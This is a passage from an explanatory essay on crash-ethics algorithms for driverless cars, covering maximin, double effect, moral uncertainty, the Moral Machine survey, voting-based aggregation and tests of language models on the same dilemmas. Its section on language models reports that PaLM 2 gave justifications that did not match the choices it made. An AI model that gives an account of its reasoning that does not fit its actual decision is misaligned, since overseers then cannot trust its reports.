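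A consequentialist can reply that we should consider how people will respond to a rule when choosing it. According to Savulescu and colleagues, utilitarians consider only the short-term and long-term consequences when deciding whether to favour people who are not responsible for a risk over people who are. If riders learn that cars aim at those wearing helmets, some may stop wearing them, and more will die in ordinary crashes.

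Whether this reply works depends on the numbers. Suppose that cars face ten such choices a year, and that ordinary crashes involve 1,000 riders who would normally wear helmets. Aiming at the helmeted rider saves 0.2 lives per choice, or two a year. If 1% of the 1,000 riders stop wearing helmets, two more people die in ordinary crashes, which cancels the gain. If more than 1% stop, the policy increases total deaths.

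A rider who calculated these risks would keep wearing her helmet, since it would help her in far more crashes than it would hurt her. The consequentialist reply works only if some riders overreact, perhaps because they have read a headline about cars that target helmets. This is plausible given what magazines were printing in 2014 and 2015, but nobody has measured whether riders react this way.

Fortune (2016) described a driverless car on a Los Angeles freeway that must react when a couch falls off the lorry ahead. Another lorry is too close behind for the car to brake. A sport utility vehicle on the left could probably take the impact, but a saloon on the right might not. Harm minimisation favours hitting the sport utility vehicle, which could discourage people from paying for crash protection. However, a heavy vehicle is also more dangerous to whoever it hits, so discouraging people from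 buying one might save lives. A helmet endangers nobody else, so the argument for sparing a motorcyclist who wears one may not apply to the driver of the sport utility vehicle.

The software cannot work out these effects in the second before a crash, so somebody has to forecast them in advance and decide which facts the car should ignore, such as whether someone is wearing a helmet. This is a workable way to run a fleet. It keeps the consequentialist aim of minimising total harm but gives up the idea that a car should always minimise harm in the crash at hand.

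Counting long-run effects may still not satisfy the helmeted rider. If forced choices were so rare that no motorcyclist stopped wearing a helmet because of them, steering toward helmeted riders rather than unhelmeted ones would save lives on balance, and a consequentialist would have to approve. The helmeted rider could still object that the car targeted her for taking a precaution.

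## Duties, rights and protecting the worst-off person

A sum of expected harm leaves out the helmeted rider's objection to what the car did to her. Duty-based theories limit what the car may do to her for the sake of others. Other theories also reject simple totals. Some consider first whoever would fare worst, and others compare people's claims one at a time.

### Killing, letting die and moving the danger

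Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. But Foot's tram driver kills somebody whichever track he takes, and an autonomous vehicle is in the same position whenever its own movement is the threat. In the example of the bend, a car that brakes in lane would kill the two pedestrians by running into them, so the distinction gives little reason to prefer braking to swerving, even though swerving picks out a new victim. The distinction matters more when the danger comes from somewhere else. Suppose a runaway lorry is heading for a child, and a robotaxi could block it only by driving its own passenger into the lorry's path. If the robotaxi stays where it is, it lets the child die, but few people would say it killed the child.

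Advance programming also removes the difference between acting and doing nothing, since the planning software issues a command whether the car brakes or swerves. Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, point out that always braking and never swerving is a policy. The car's makers would have to defend it if the car hit a child when it could have swerved into a wall. Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, holds that the basic ethics of programming decisions are the same whether the car learns its behaviour or follows written rules.

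There may still be a difference between leaving a danger where it is and moving it onto somebody new. Lawlor (2022) asks how anyone could justify telling cars not to swerve while accepting that it is right to divert the trolley. One possible answer depends on where the danger was originally heading. For a car, that has to mean something like the place where people should expect it to be, rather than where it would go without steering, because a car has to steer on a bend just to stay in its lane. Someone on the pavement is entitled not to expect a car there, whether a driver turns the wheel in a panic or an engineer chose the manoeuvre a year earlier.

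On this view, mounting the pavement is wrong even though it has the lowest total risk. But the view doesn't settle whether the car should brake in lane or hit the barrier, because the pedestrians have a right not to be run over and the passenger has a right not to be driven into it.

Robinson and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a human driver swerves into the autonomous vehicle's lane. The vehicle can brake and hit that car head-on, cross into the opposite lane and hit a different car, or mount the pavement and hit a pedestrian. The German commission's rule against sacrificing uninvolved people seems to protect the pedestrian. But Robinson and colleagues ask whether someone on the pavement is already involved, or becomes involved only when the vehicle decides to swerve. If everyone outside the vehicle's current path is uninvolved, the rule means the vehicle must always hit whatever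 is in front of it.

In 1996, the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined a case that tests whether choosing a policy in advance can justify killing (described in Nyholm, 2023, *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*). The makers of a self-driving ambulance must program it either always to get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if it hits pedestrians on the way, or never to do so. Suppose the first setting would save twenty patients a year and kill five pedestrians. People who didn't know whether they would be patients or pedestrians would have a better chance of surviving with that setting, but many would still refuse to build the ambulance.

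Foot's account explains why, since the ambulance would break a duty not to harm in order to bring aid. The ambulance case supports the idea that some duties still apply when engineers act in advance. It is weaker evidence against mounting the pavement, because the car on the bend will probably harm somebody whatever it does.

### Double effect

The doctrine of double effect, usually credited to Thomas Aquinas, forbids causing harm intentionally, even to bring about something good. It sometimes permits a good act with a harmful side effect, provided the good is in proportion to the harm. Arfini, Spinelli and Chiffi (2022), in *Ethics of Self-driving Cars*, give an example that can test the doctrine. A huge beam falls in front of an autonomous vehicle on a fast road. The vehicle can go left and kill a motorcyclist without a helmet, go right and probably kill one with a helmet, or go straight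 and kill its passenger.

None of these manoeuvres requires anyone to be hit. Going right would be even better if there were no motorcyclist there. The helmeted rider's death would therefore be a side effect, and the doctrine might permit it. In *Ethics for Robots* (2019), the philosopher Derek Leben similarly thinks the word "target" is misleading because the software's purpose is not to harm anybody. The philosopher John Harris, whose criticism Nyholm reports, still objects to a car judging who lives or dies.

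The doctrine would more clearly forbid a car whose brakes have failed from driving into the back of an occupied car to slow itself down before a crowded crossing. This resembles pushing the heavy man off the footbridge, because both use a person to stop a vehicle.

A planner may have no intentions, but engineers could roughly test whether its path uses a person as a means by removing that person from a simulation and checking whether the path still works. Without the bystander, mounting the pavement becomes a better option, so the bystander was not a means. Without the occupied car, the path no longer works for the vehicle with failed brakes, which suggests that the occupants were a means. But if the engineers remove only the occupants and leave their car in place, the path still works, which suggests that harm to the occupants was a side effect. Anyone applying the doctrine has to decide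 which version of the test counts.

No option on the bend uses a person as a means, so the doctrine requires only that the good be in proportion to the harm, which is similar to comparing totals. The objection to moving danger onto a bystander rules out more options than the doctrine does.

### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

Rawls thought that people behind the veil of ignorance would choose the maximin rule. In 2017 Leben proposed that vehicles should follow this rule in collisions. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes the steps. The software estimates each person's probability of survival for each available manoeuvre, then chooses the manoeuvre whose lowest survival probability is highest.

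| Option | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Passenger | Bystander | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| B: steer into the barrier | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C: mount the pavement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The car brakes in lane, because 0.70 is the highest figure in the last column.

If two manoeuvres tie on the lowest chance of survival, the software compares the next-lowest, a rule economists call leximin. Suppose each of the two pedestrians has only a 0.60 chance of surviving option A, and the bystander has the same chance in option C. The next-lowest chance is 0.60 for A and 0.98 for C, so the car chooses C and mounts the pavement.

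Philosophical Disquisitions describes the step slightly differently, as eliminating the tied values and then repeating the comparison. If the software eliminates every 0.60 rather than just one from each row, the lowest remaining figure is 0.99 for A and 0.98 for C. An engineer would need to rule out that reading, because it makes the car brake in lane and put two people at serious risk instead of one, in order to give its passenger an extra percentage point of safety.

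Small changes in the estimates can also change which option Leben's algorithm selects. In the blog's example, slowing down leaves each of four pedestrians with a 0.05 chance of surviving, while swerving into a wall leaves the passenger with a 0.01 chance. Everyone who isn't hit has a 0.99 chance. Maximin selects slowing down, even though it causes 3.81 expected deaths and swerving causes 1.03. If the 0.05 and 0.01 are swapped, it selects swerving.

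In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Keeling (2018) objects that the rule can require large sacrifices from many people for a tiny gain to one. In an invented example, one manoeuvre gives one person a 0.02 chance of surviving and ten others a 0.03 chance each, while another gives that person a 0.01 chance and the others a 0.99 chance each. Maximin favours the first manoeuvre, which improves one person's chance by one percentage point but leads to almost ten more expected deaths among the others.

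Keeling also doubts that Rawls's argument applies to collisions. Rawls was choosing principles for the basic institutions of a society, and he assumed that people behind the veil had no idea how likely they were to end up in each position. The people in Leben's version are choosing between options with different chances of survival. Everyone has reason to want survival, but it is less obvious that a probability of survival is a good of the same kind.

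Keeling relies here on a standard axiom of decision theory. If you prefer A to B and B to C, there must be some chance of C small enough that you would accept it to get A instead of B. Most people, for example, accept a tiny risk of death to avoid a long walk. But under maximin, the worst position determines the choice even if the crash involves a million people, each with only a one-in-a-million chance of being in that position.

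Leben replies that any moral rule will produce counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently, and that this one may seem less strange to somebody who doesn't know who they will be. That doesn't help much with the eleven people, because behind the veil each of them would have about a 3% chance of surviving the first manoeuvre and a 90% chance of surviving the second.

Leben also defends maximin without relying on Rawls's account of institutions. He argues that morality developed to help self-interested creatures cooperate, and that maximin is the best solution to the problem of cooperation. But it is hard to see why eleven self-interested people would agree to the first manoeuvre.

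A more promising reply is to treat figures as tied when they differ by less than the car's margin of error. The software could not reliably tell 0.01 from 0.02, so it would compare the next-lowest figures, 0.99 and 0.03, and save the ten. This creates a smaller problem, because two figures can each be tied with a third but not with each other. With a margin of 0.05, a minimum of 0.54 is tied with both 0.50 and 0.58, but those two are not tied with each other. The result could depend on which pair the software compares first.

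Leben expects the choice of rule to matter mostly through small adjustments. If a path has a risk score of 10 for the passenger and 80 for a cyclist, harm minimisation adds the two and scores the path 90, his rule uses the higher score, 80, and a selfish rule counts only the passenger's 10. He predicts that over millions of journeys harm minimisation would lead to fewer collisions, while his rule might lead to fewer fatal ones. He suggests testing this in simulation.

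### Claims on the vehicle

Claim-based theories compare complaints person by person, so many small ones cannot add up to outweigh one person's large one. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) develops a version for cars called Ethical Valence Theory. The theory applies only when every available manoeuvre would endanger somebody or break a traffic rule.

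Every road user has a claim not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger if the injury would be worse. The software estimates harm by multiplying the person's change of speed in the collision by a vulnerability factor. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find protecting them. In one sample ranking, young pedestrians come first, followed by old pedestrians, young car passengers, old car passengers, adult pedestrians and adult car passengers.

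The car then uses a "moral profile" to settle conflicts between its passengers and people outside. Under risk-averse altruism, it protects the person with the highest valence unless that puts its passengers at severe risk. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers unless that puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk. A risk counts as severe above a change of speed of about 25 kilometres an hour for a pedestrian and 28 for people in a frontal car crash.

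Evans and colleagues analyse a case in which an autonomous vehicle carrying one young person and two adults must hit another car, a young pedestrian or a wall. Each manoeuvre has an 80% chance of going as planned and a 20% chance of ending in a neighbouring outcome. The figures below are for a speed of 54 kilometres an hour.

| Manoeuvre | Expected harm to the vehicle's passengers | Expected harm to the pedestrian |
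|---|---|---|
| Hit the other car | 7.02 | 1.57 |
| Hit the pedestrian | 2.46 | 12.57 |
| Hit the wall | 12.64 | 1.57 |

Hitting the pedestrian would not itself harm the passengers. Their expected harm of 2.46 comes from a 10% chance of hitting the other car instead (a harm of 8.77) and a 10% chance of hitting the wall (a harm of 15.80).

At this speed, every collision exceeds the threshold. The altruistic car therefore gives priority to its passengers and runs over the pedestrian, while the egoistic car gives priority to the people outside and hits the wall. At 27 kilometres an hour, hitting the pedestrian or the wall is no longer severe, and each car does the opposite. A buyer who chose altruism to protect children on foot might be surprised that the car would run over a pedestrian at higher speeds.

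The reversal happens because each profile gives one side complete priority up to the threshold and then switches. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem extreme and that many compromises are possible. A car could instead give the passengers' claim gradually more weight as their risk rose, but its makers would then have to choose the rate.

The sample ranking also conflicts with the German commission's ban on distinguishing people by personal features. Evans and colleagues suggest that ranking only by type of road user, such as cyclist or pedestrian, might comply. A later version, *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023), combines the theory with pre-defined parameters for the risk of each possible accident.

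### Age, fault and consent

Old people's frailty strengthens their claim to protection, but some people would give the young priority because they have more life ahead of them. Leben would let a car consider physical facts such as age and size when it estimates risk, but not social facts such as religion or occupation. He also thinks people behind the veil might want to multiply each person's chance of survival by that person's remaining healthy years, although he expects this would cause outrage.

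Maximin favors the older person when each person's score is their chance of survival multiplied by their remaining years of life, which is the opposite of what supporters of that calculation want. Suppose a car must hit either someone with 30 years left or someone with 5, and whoever it hits has a 0.1 chance of surviving. If it hits the younger person, the scores are 3 for them and 5 for the older person. If it hits the older person, the scores are 30 for the younger person and 0.5 for the older one. Maximin selects the option with the higher minimum score, 3 rather than 0.5, so the car hits the younger person.

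Fault seems relevant when someone has caused the danger, like a driver who swerved into the wrong lane. Arfini and colleagues reject a general rule of sparing people who obey the law, because an offence may be trivial and unrelated to the crash. They also reject making those who impose a risk bear its consequences, because everyone on the road imposes some risk.

But ignoring fault altogether would let people exploit the car. Arfini and colleagues describe two human drivers who fill every lane of a bridge because they know a car that minimises harm will swerve off the edge to avoid them. A narrower rule could forbid the car to harm others in order to protect anyone who deliberately creates a danger. But the car would have to recognise intent, and a driver in the wrong lane may be having a heart attack.

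The passenger's claim to protection might be weaker because she chose to ride. Evans and colleagues give a reason to think it is stronger: she expects the car to act on her behalf, as she would if she were driving. Neither argument seems decisive, since taking a taxi isn't agreeing to be sacrificed, and pedestrians never agreed to her having a car that favors her. A company could tell passengers its policy when they book, but a child in the back seat would still not have consented.

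### Choosing between theories under uncertainty

An engineer who has considered all these arguments may still not know which theory is right. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Moral Uncertainty* (2017), Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim proposed that programmers take this uncertainty into account instead of following the theory they find most plausible. Programmers would give each theory a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and choose the option with the best expected moral value. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book by the philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, calls this approach maximising expected choiceworthiness.

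Suppose an engineer has a credence of 0.6 in harm minimisation, which scores each option on the bend by its total risk, and 0.4 in maximin, which scores each option by the greatest risk to any one person. Lower scores are better.

| Option | Harm minimisation (0.6) | Maximin (0.4) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.486 |
| B: steer into the barrier | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
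| C: mount the pavement | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.412 |

The car mounts the pavement. It would brake in lane only if the engineer's credence in maximin were above about 0.66.

This assumes that a difference of 0.1 matters equally on both scales, but neither theory gives a reason to think so. If differences on the maximin scale matter three times as much, braking scores 0.726 and mounting the pavement scores 0.732, so the car brakes even though the engineer's credences haven't changed.

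Ranking the options avoids the problem of scale. In Borda voting with three options, an option gets 2 points for ranking first under a theory, 1 for second and 0 for last, and the engineer weights these points by their credence in that theory. With a credence of 0.7 in maximin and 0.3 in harm minimisation, braking gets 1.4 points, mounting the pavement 1.3 and hitting the barrier 0.3. But suppose the planner generates a second path into the barrier, slightly worse than the first. The points now run from 3 to 0, so braking gets 2.1 and mounting the pavement 2.3. The car then mounts the pavement instead of braking because of an extra path that ranks first under neither theory. Real planners generate many similar paths, so this could happen often.

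A theory with absolute duties is difficult to combine with others. If it forbids the car from redirecting danger onto a bystander, whatever the consequences, its objection to option C is infinite, and even a credence of one in a million rules that option out. An engineer could instead give the duty a finite weight, for example by counting the bystander's risk three times. Option C then scores 1.22 under the duty-based theory, and the other options keep their total risks as scores. If the engineer divides belief between this theory and harm minimisation, a credence of just over 0.10 in the duty-based theory is enough to send the car into the barrier.

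Someone also has to set the credence for each moral theory, and one engineer's opinions are a poor basis for programming a whole fleet. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) propose an empirical approach to capturing moral uncertainty in AI systems in *Computer Says I Don't Know*. Credences based on what people say or choose would show how moral opinion is divided, but not whether the most popular theory is correct.

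## Asking the public what the vehicle should do

If experts can't agree on a moral theory, a government or manufacturer could ask the people who will live with the result. These include pedestrians who never ride in a driverless car, because they can't opt out of the settings of the cars around them. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) gave a practical reason to ask, arguing that even a solution all ethicists accepted would be useless if citizens disagreed with it and refused to use the cars. The 2016 surveys on buying driverless cars had already suggested that some people would refuse.

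Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) argued in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that software could make ethical decisions by combining people's opinions, even if nobody could say which ethical principles were correct. They quoted other researchers' suggestion that the combined view might be morally better than any individual's, because people's mistakes would cancel out. But mistakes cancel out only if they differ from person to person, so if most people undervalue the homeless, averaging millions of answers preserves that error.

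### The Moral Machine experiment

The Moral Machine was a website that presented dilemmas about driverless cars as a kind of game. Its makers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put it online in June 2016 and let anyone play rather than recruiting a sample. Players could share a summary of their choices on social networks, and the site went viral. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions, in ten languages.

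In every dilemma, the car's brakes fail and it must either stay on course or swerve. Each option kills between one and five characters. The twenty possible characters include executives, athletes, homeless people, babies, dogs and cats. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal, while swerving into a barrier kills the man, woman and boy in the car. The player clicks on the outcome they prefer.

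A session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and there were two each on species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. In each dilemma, the site also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a given group, whether passengers were at risk, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Together these nine attributes allowed about 26 million different dilemmas.

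Because the site varied the attributes at random, Awad and colleagues could estimate the effect of each one by subtraction. For age, the calculation was:

effect = probability of sparing the younger group − probability of sparing the older group

Averaged over all the other attributes, the probability that players spared the younger group was 0.49 higher than the probability that they spared the older group. Since players always spared one group or the other, the two probabilities add up to 1, so players must have spared the younger group about 75% of the time.

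The table gives all nine effects. The figures for age and for staying on course come from the experiment itself. Most of the others are rounded values that Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) later used for comparison in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*. The effect of number ranked between those of species and age. The last column converts each effect into the approximate share of choices that favored the more popular option.

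| Players tended to prefer | Effect | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Sparing humans over pets | 0.6 | 80% |
| Sparing more characters over fewer | 0.5–0.6 | 75–80% |
| Sparing the young over the old | 0.49 | 75% |
| Sparing pedestrians who cross legally over those who don't | 0.3–0.4 | 65–70% |
| Sparing people of higher status over lower | 0.3 | 65% |
| Sparing the fit over the large | 0.2 | 60% |
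| Sparing women over men | 0.1 | 55% |
| Sparing pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

The researchers also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. Players were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an adult, and they spared a criminal less often than a dog.

The direction of each preference is better established than its rank in the table, which depends partly on how the researchers built the dilemmas. In the age dilemmas, for example, one side was always younger than the other. Awad and colleagues later added some dilemmas with similar groups on both sides but left them out of the main results. They expected giving these dilemmas equal weight to halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, and to increase the effect of crossing legally. Age would then drop to about 0.25 and rank below crossing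 legally.

The researchers calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 participants, then grouped the countries with the most similar results and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

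The clusters differed mainly in the strength of their preferences. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for sparing women and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. A carmaker that followed local opinion would therefore have to reprogram its cars at some borders, and its cars might favour high-status people more in more unequal countries.

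The players were not a representative sample of any population. About 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. The countries in the clusters had between 101 and 448,125 participants each, so a few countries dominate the global figures. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census data on age, gender, income and education. Every effect kept its direction and rank except the small preference for pedestrians. This is reassuring, but it assumes that people who played the game think like demographically similar people who didn't.

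The dilemmas also left out uncertainty. Players knew exactly who would die and who was a doctor, which no car could know. Awad and colleagues acknowledged that this was technologically unrealistic but said the simplification kept the project manageable.

### From individual answers to a collective choice

Noothigattu and colleagues used about 18.3 million of these decisions, from 1.3 million people, to build a system that could choose for a car. They intended it only for cases in which every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law did not settle what to do. It works in four steps:

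1. Each voter compares pairs of outcomes. The software describes an outcome by 23 features, such as the number of girls, the total number of characters, and whether they are crossing legally.
2. The software learns a weight for each feature from each voter's choices. An outcome's score for that voter is the weighted sum of its features.
3. The software averages all the voters' weights into a single set. It does this in advance, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult a million models.
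4. In a dilemma, the car scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the highest score.

The second step allows for people being inconsistent. The larger the difference between two scores, the more likely the voter is to choose the higher one:

probability of choosing x over z = Φ(score of x − score of z)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a difference of 0 gives a probability of 50% and a difference of 1 gives 84%.

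Suppose a car must either hit a barrier and kill its two adult passengers or stay on course and kill a child. In this example with invented weights, three voters each give an adult's death a weight of −1 but disagree about the weight of the child's death.

| | Weight on the child's death | Score for hitting the barrier | Score for staying on course | Chance of choosing to stay on course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
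| Voter 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 84% |
| Voter 2 | −1.5 | −2 | −1.5 | 69% |
| Voter 3 | −5 | −2 | −5 | 0.1% |
| Average weights | −2.5 | −2 | −2.5 | |

Averaging the weights gives extra influence to anyone with an extreme view, so the car drives into the barrier even though two of the three voters would rather it stayed on course. If the system instead averaged the voters' chances of choosing each option, staying on course would win with 51%.

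This kind of mismatch is rare in the real data. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the shortcut with a vote among the individual models in 3,000 test dilemmas. The two methods chose the same outcome 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. But these figures only compare two ways of combining the same models, and don't show that the models represent the voters accurately.

The software may not have learned each voter's preferences accurately. In a simulation with artificial voters and only ten features, it reached the right collective choice 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% of the time with 100. The real voters made about 14 comparisons each, and the software had to learn 23 weights from them, so very different weights could fit the same person's answers. The researchers expected many of these errors to cancel out in the average, and pointed to later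 work that improved the models by assuming that voters resemble one another.

Adding a path doesn't change the scores of the others, so the system avoids the problem that extra paths caused for Borda voting between moral theories. Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that, under their model of voters, the highest-scoring option is an acceptable winner under all the common voting rules, so nobody has to choose between the rules.

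Voting has other problems. A voter who understood the averaging could exaggerate, for example by answering every dilemma as if only children mattered. A minority with moderate views might lose nearly every time its members disagreed with everyone else. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) refers to this sort of danger in its title.

The system also doesn't account for probabilities or degrees of injury, which its designers list as a limitation, so it couldn't choose between the three options in the example of the bend. The designers also questioned whether the features should include gender and profession, which is a moral judgement that someone has to make before anybody votes.

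### The option to treat people equally

Players of the Moral Machine couldn't say that a car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this made players appear to prefer inequality. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed, with one question per attribute. About half had to choose between two groups, such as killing men to save women or the reverse. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

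87.7% of people chose to save women over men when they had to choose between them, but 97.9% chose to treat men and women equally when that was an option. About 80% chose to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

The 87.7% is much higher than the roughly 55% of Moral Machine choices that favoured women. Bigman and Gray regarded their forced-choice results as a close match for the original, and both sets of results do favour women. But Moral Machine players could also decide by who was crossing legally or whether the car had to swerve, whereas people answering this question had only gender to go on. The strength of a preference in such surveys depends heavily on what else is in the question.

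In a second study, with 843 Americans, the equality option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred to allow a car on the road that considered only the situation, such as the number of people at risk, over one that also considered personal features.

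Awad and colleagues replied that the first study's wording had made equality too attractive, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third didn't. They suggested that one could just as accurately describe the third option as indiscriminately killing children and elderly people. The second study's more neutral wording had reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

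They also published previously unused data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 decisions, players could set a slider for each attribute to show how much it should matter, with the midpoint meaning that both sides should be treated equally. The settings chosen by 585,531 players confirmed strong preferences for saving humans, more lives, younger people and pedestrians who cross legally. Equality was the most common setting for gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians, all of which had shown weak effects in the original experiment. The one clear reversal was on social status, where players had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but, when asked directly, wanted cars to treat everyone the same.

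Each slider started at an estimate of the player's preference, based on their earlier answers, so players who left a slider alone would have seemed to confirm the original result. But players moved the status slider to the middle, even though it started the same way. The starting positions therefore can't fully explain why the preference for the young persisted.

The Moral Machine researchers and Bigman and Gray both found that people want cars to save more lives and to ignore social status. They disagree about age, which is also where the Moral Machine's results conflict most with the German commission's ban on distinguishing people by personal features. People's answers depend on whether they judge particular crashes, set a slider or choose a general rule. Legislators have to write a general rule, so Bigman and Gray's question is closer to their decision. The Moral Machine is probably a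 better guide to how people will react when a car has killed a child to save an elderly man.

### Time pressure and no preference

In November 2021, another group of researchers surveyed 406 people to test whether more realistic conditions would change people's answers. The survey, published in 2023, used eight dilemmas that differed only in the number of people at risk and the colour of the traffic light. Participants saw each scene as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and could say they had no preference. Some participants had only 15 seconds to answer.

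In 62.5% of answers, participants wanted the car to swerve, putting its passengers at risk to spare the pedestrians. They wanted it to continue in 18.6% and had no preference in 18.9%. If the survey had forced a choice, support for swerving could have ranged from 62.5% to 81.4%, depending on how the answers with no preference split. As in the Moral Machine, people tended to favour the larger group and those who obeyed the signal. Their viewpoint made no clear difference.

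People with a time limit were more likely to choose swerving. The limit was generous, since people in a trial run without one took 15.5 seconds on average, and a driver in an emergency may have a second or two. It is also unclear why hurried answers should guide a car's programming. They may help predict what human drivers would do, but engineers and legislators have months to decide, so considered answers are more relevant to them.

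### Preferences as evidence

A more basic objection is that a preference doesn't justify anything, however carefully researchers measure it. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the Moral Machine forced people to choose between Black and white pedestrians. The results might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that cars should act on it. A voting system that included race among its features would learn the bias and apply it. Its designers could prevent that by leaving race out, but then they would be relying on a moral principle that didn't come from the vote.

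For similar reasons, *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to using the experiment as a benchmark for whether a machine's decisions are moral. A benchmark needs correct answers, which a survey can't supply by showing which answers are common. The paper notes that Awad called the experiment's purpose purely descriptive, although he and two of his co-authors also helped design the voting system.

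In the original paper, Awad and colleagues argued that policymakers should consider public preferences but need not follow them. They wrote that policymakers who decide against letting cars favour children should be ready to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. Savulescu and colleagues would give public preferences a larger role, but only after screening them for bias, checking whether they are consistent with one another, and comparing them with expert views.

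The preference for high-status people fails this kind of test because the players rejected it when they set the sliders. The preference for saving more lives does much better. It appears in every survey described here, and the main ethical theories give at least some reason for it, though many limit what a car may do to save more people. The preference for the young remains doubtful because people contradict themselves about it and ethicists disagree.

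Treating public preferences as evidence is more defensible than counting them as votes, but it gives up much of what made voting attractive. Voting was supposed to let the public settle questions on which experts disagree. If experts decide which preferences are biased, they will face the same disagreements again. Surveys can still narrow the options by showing which rules almost nobody would accept.

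### Putting the same dilemmas to language models

Carmakers have begun to put language models into driving software, so researchers have also asked these models what the car should do. In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) presented up to 50,000 of the dilemmas as text to each of four models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose one of the two outcomes about 95% of the time, PaLM 2 almost always, and Llama 2 about 80% of the time. Takemoto left out a larger version of Llama 2 because it almost never gave a usable answer.

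Most of the models preferred humans to pets and larger groups to smaller ones, as people did, but their preferences were often stronger. PaLM 2 also gave explanations that didn't fit the dilemmas. When both groups were the same size, it often justified its choice by saying that fewer people would die. It gave the same reason when it had chosen to save the smaller group.

Ahmad and Takemoto extended the test to 52 models. They calculated the nine effects for each model and measured how far these were from the human ones:

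distance = √[(difference in effect 1)² + … + (difference in effect 9)²]

A model that matched people perfectly would have a distance of 0. The GPT-4 versions came closest, at 0.6 to 0.8, followed by the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama at 0.7 to 0.8. The median was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open-source ones. Larger open-source models tended to be closer to people, but newer versions were not reliably better. The distance for the 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from 0.8 in version 3 to 1.6 in version 3.1.

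A model that tossed a coin in every dilemma would have nine effects of zero, and its distance from the human values in the table above would be about 1.1. The typical open-source model was therefore no closer to the human values than a coin toss would be. Some models had preferences opposite to those of humans, and others exaggerated human preferences. GPT-4's effects for species and number were above 0.9, so it spared humans, or the larger group, at least 95% of the time.

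Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations, nearly all from 2024 and 2025, with 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He found that the distance between a model's answers and people's is proportional to the model's size raised to the power −0.10. Making a model ten times larger reduces the distance by about 21%, and halving it would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size explained about half of the variation in distance. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, especially among the smaller models.

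The language of the question can also affect the answer. Ahmad and Takemoto cite research in which models showed different moral biases in different languages. A car that consulted such a model might treat a pedestrian differently depending on whether its software used English or Japanese.

A short distance is also a questionable goal. If a model matched people exactly on species, number, law, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians, but ignored age, gender, fitness and status, as most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted, its distance would be about 0.6, no better than the best GPT-4 version's. It could improve its score by learning to favour executives over homeless people. Such distances measure how well a model reproduces the average answer of website visitors who were mostly young and male.

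These tests reveal even less about driving. The model reads who is in the road, what each manoeuvre will do and who will die, so it skips the perception and prediction that a car would have to do first. Ahmad and Takemoto add that the larger models, whose choices were closest to people's, are too slow for decisions that a car must make in milliseconds. The tests of Alpamayo 1.5 also suggested that a model's written choice may not determine where the car goes.

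## Sharing out risk in ordinary driving

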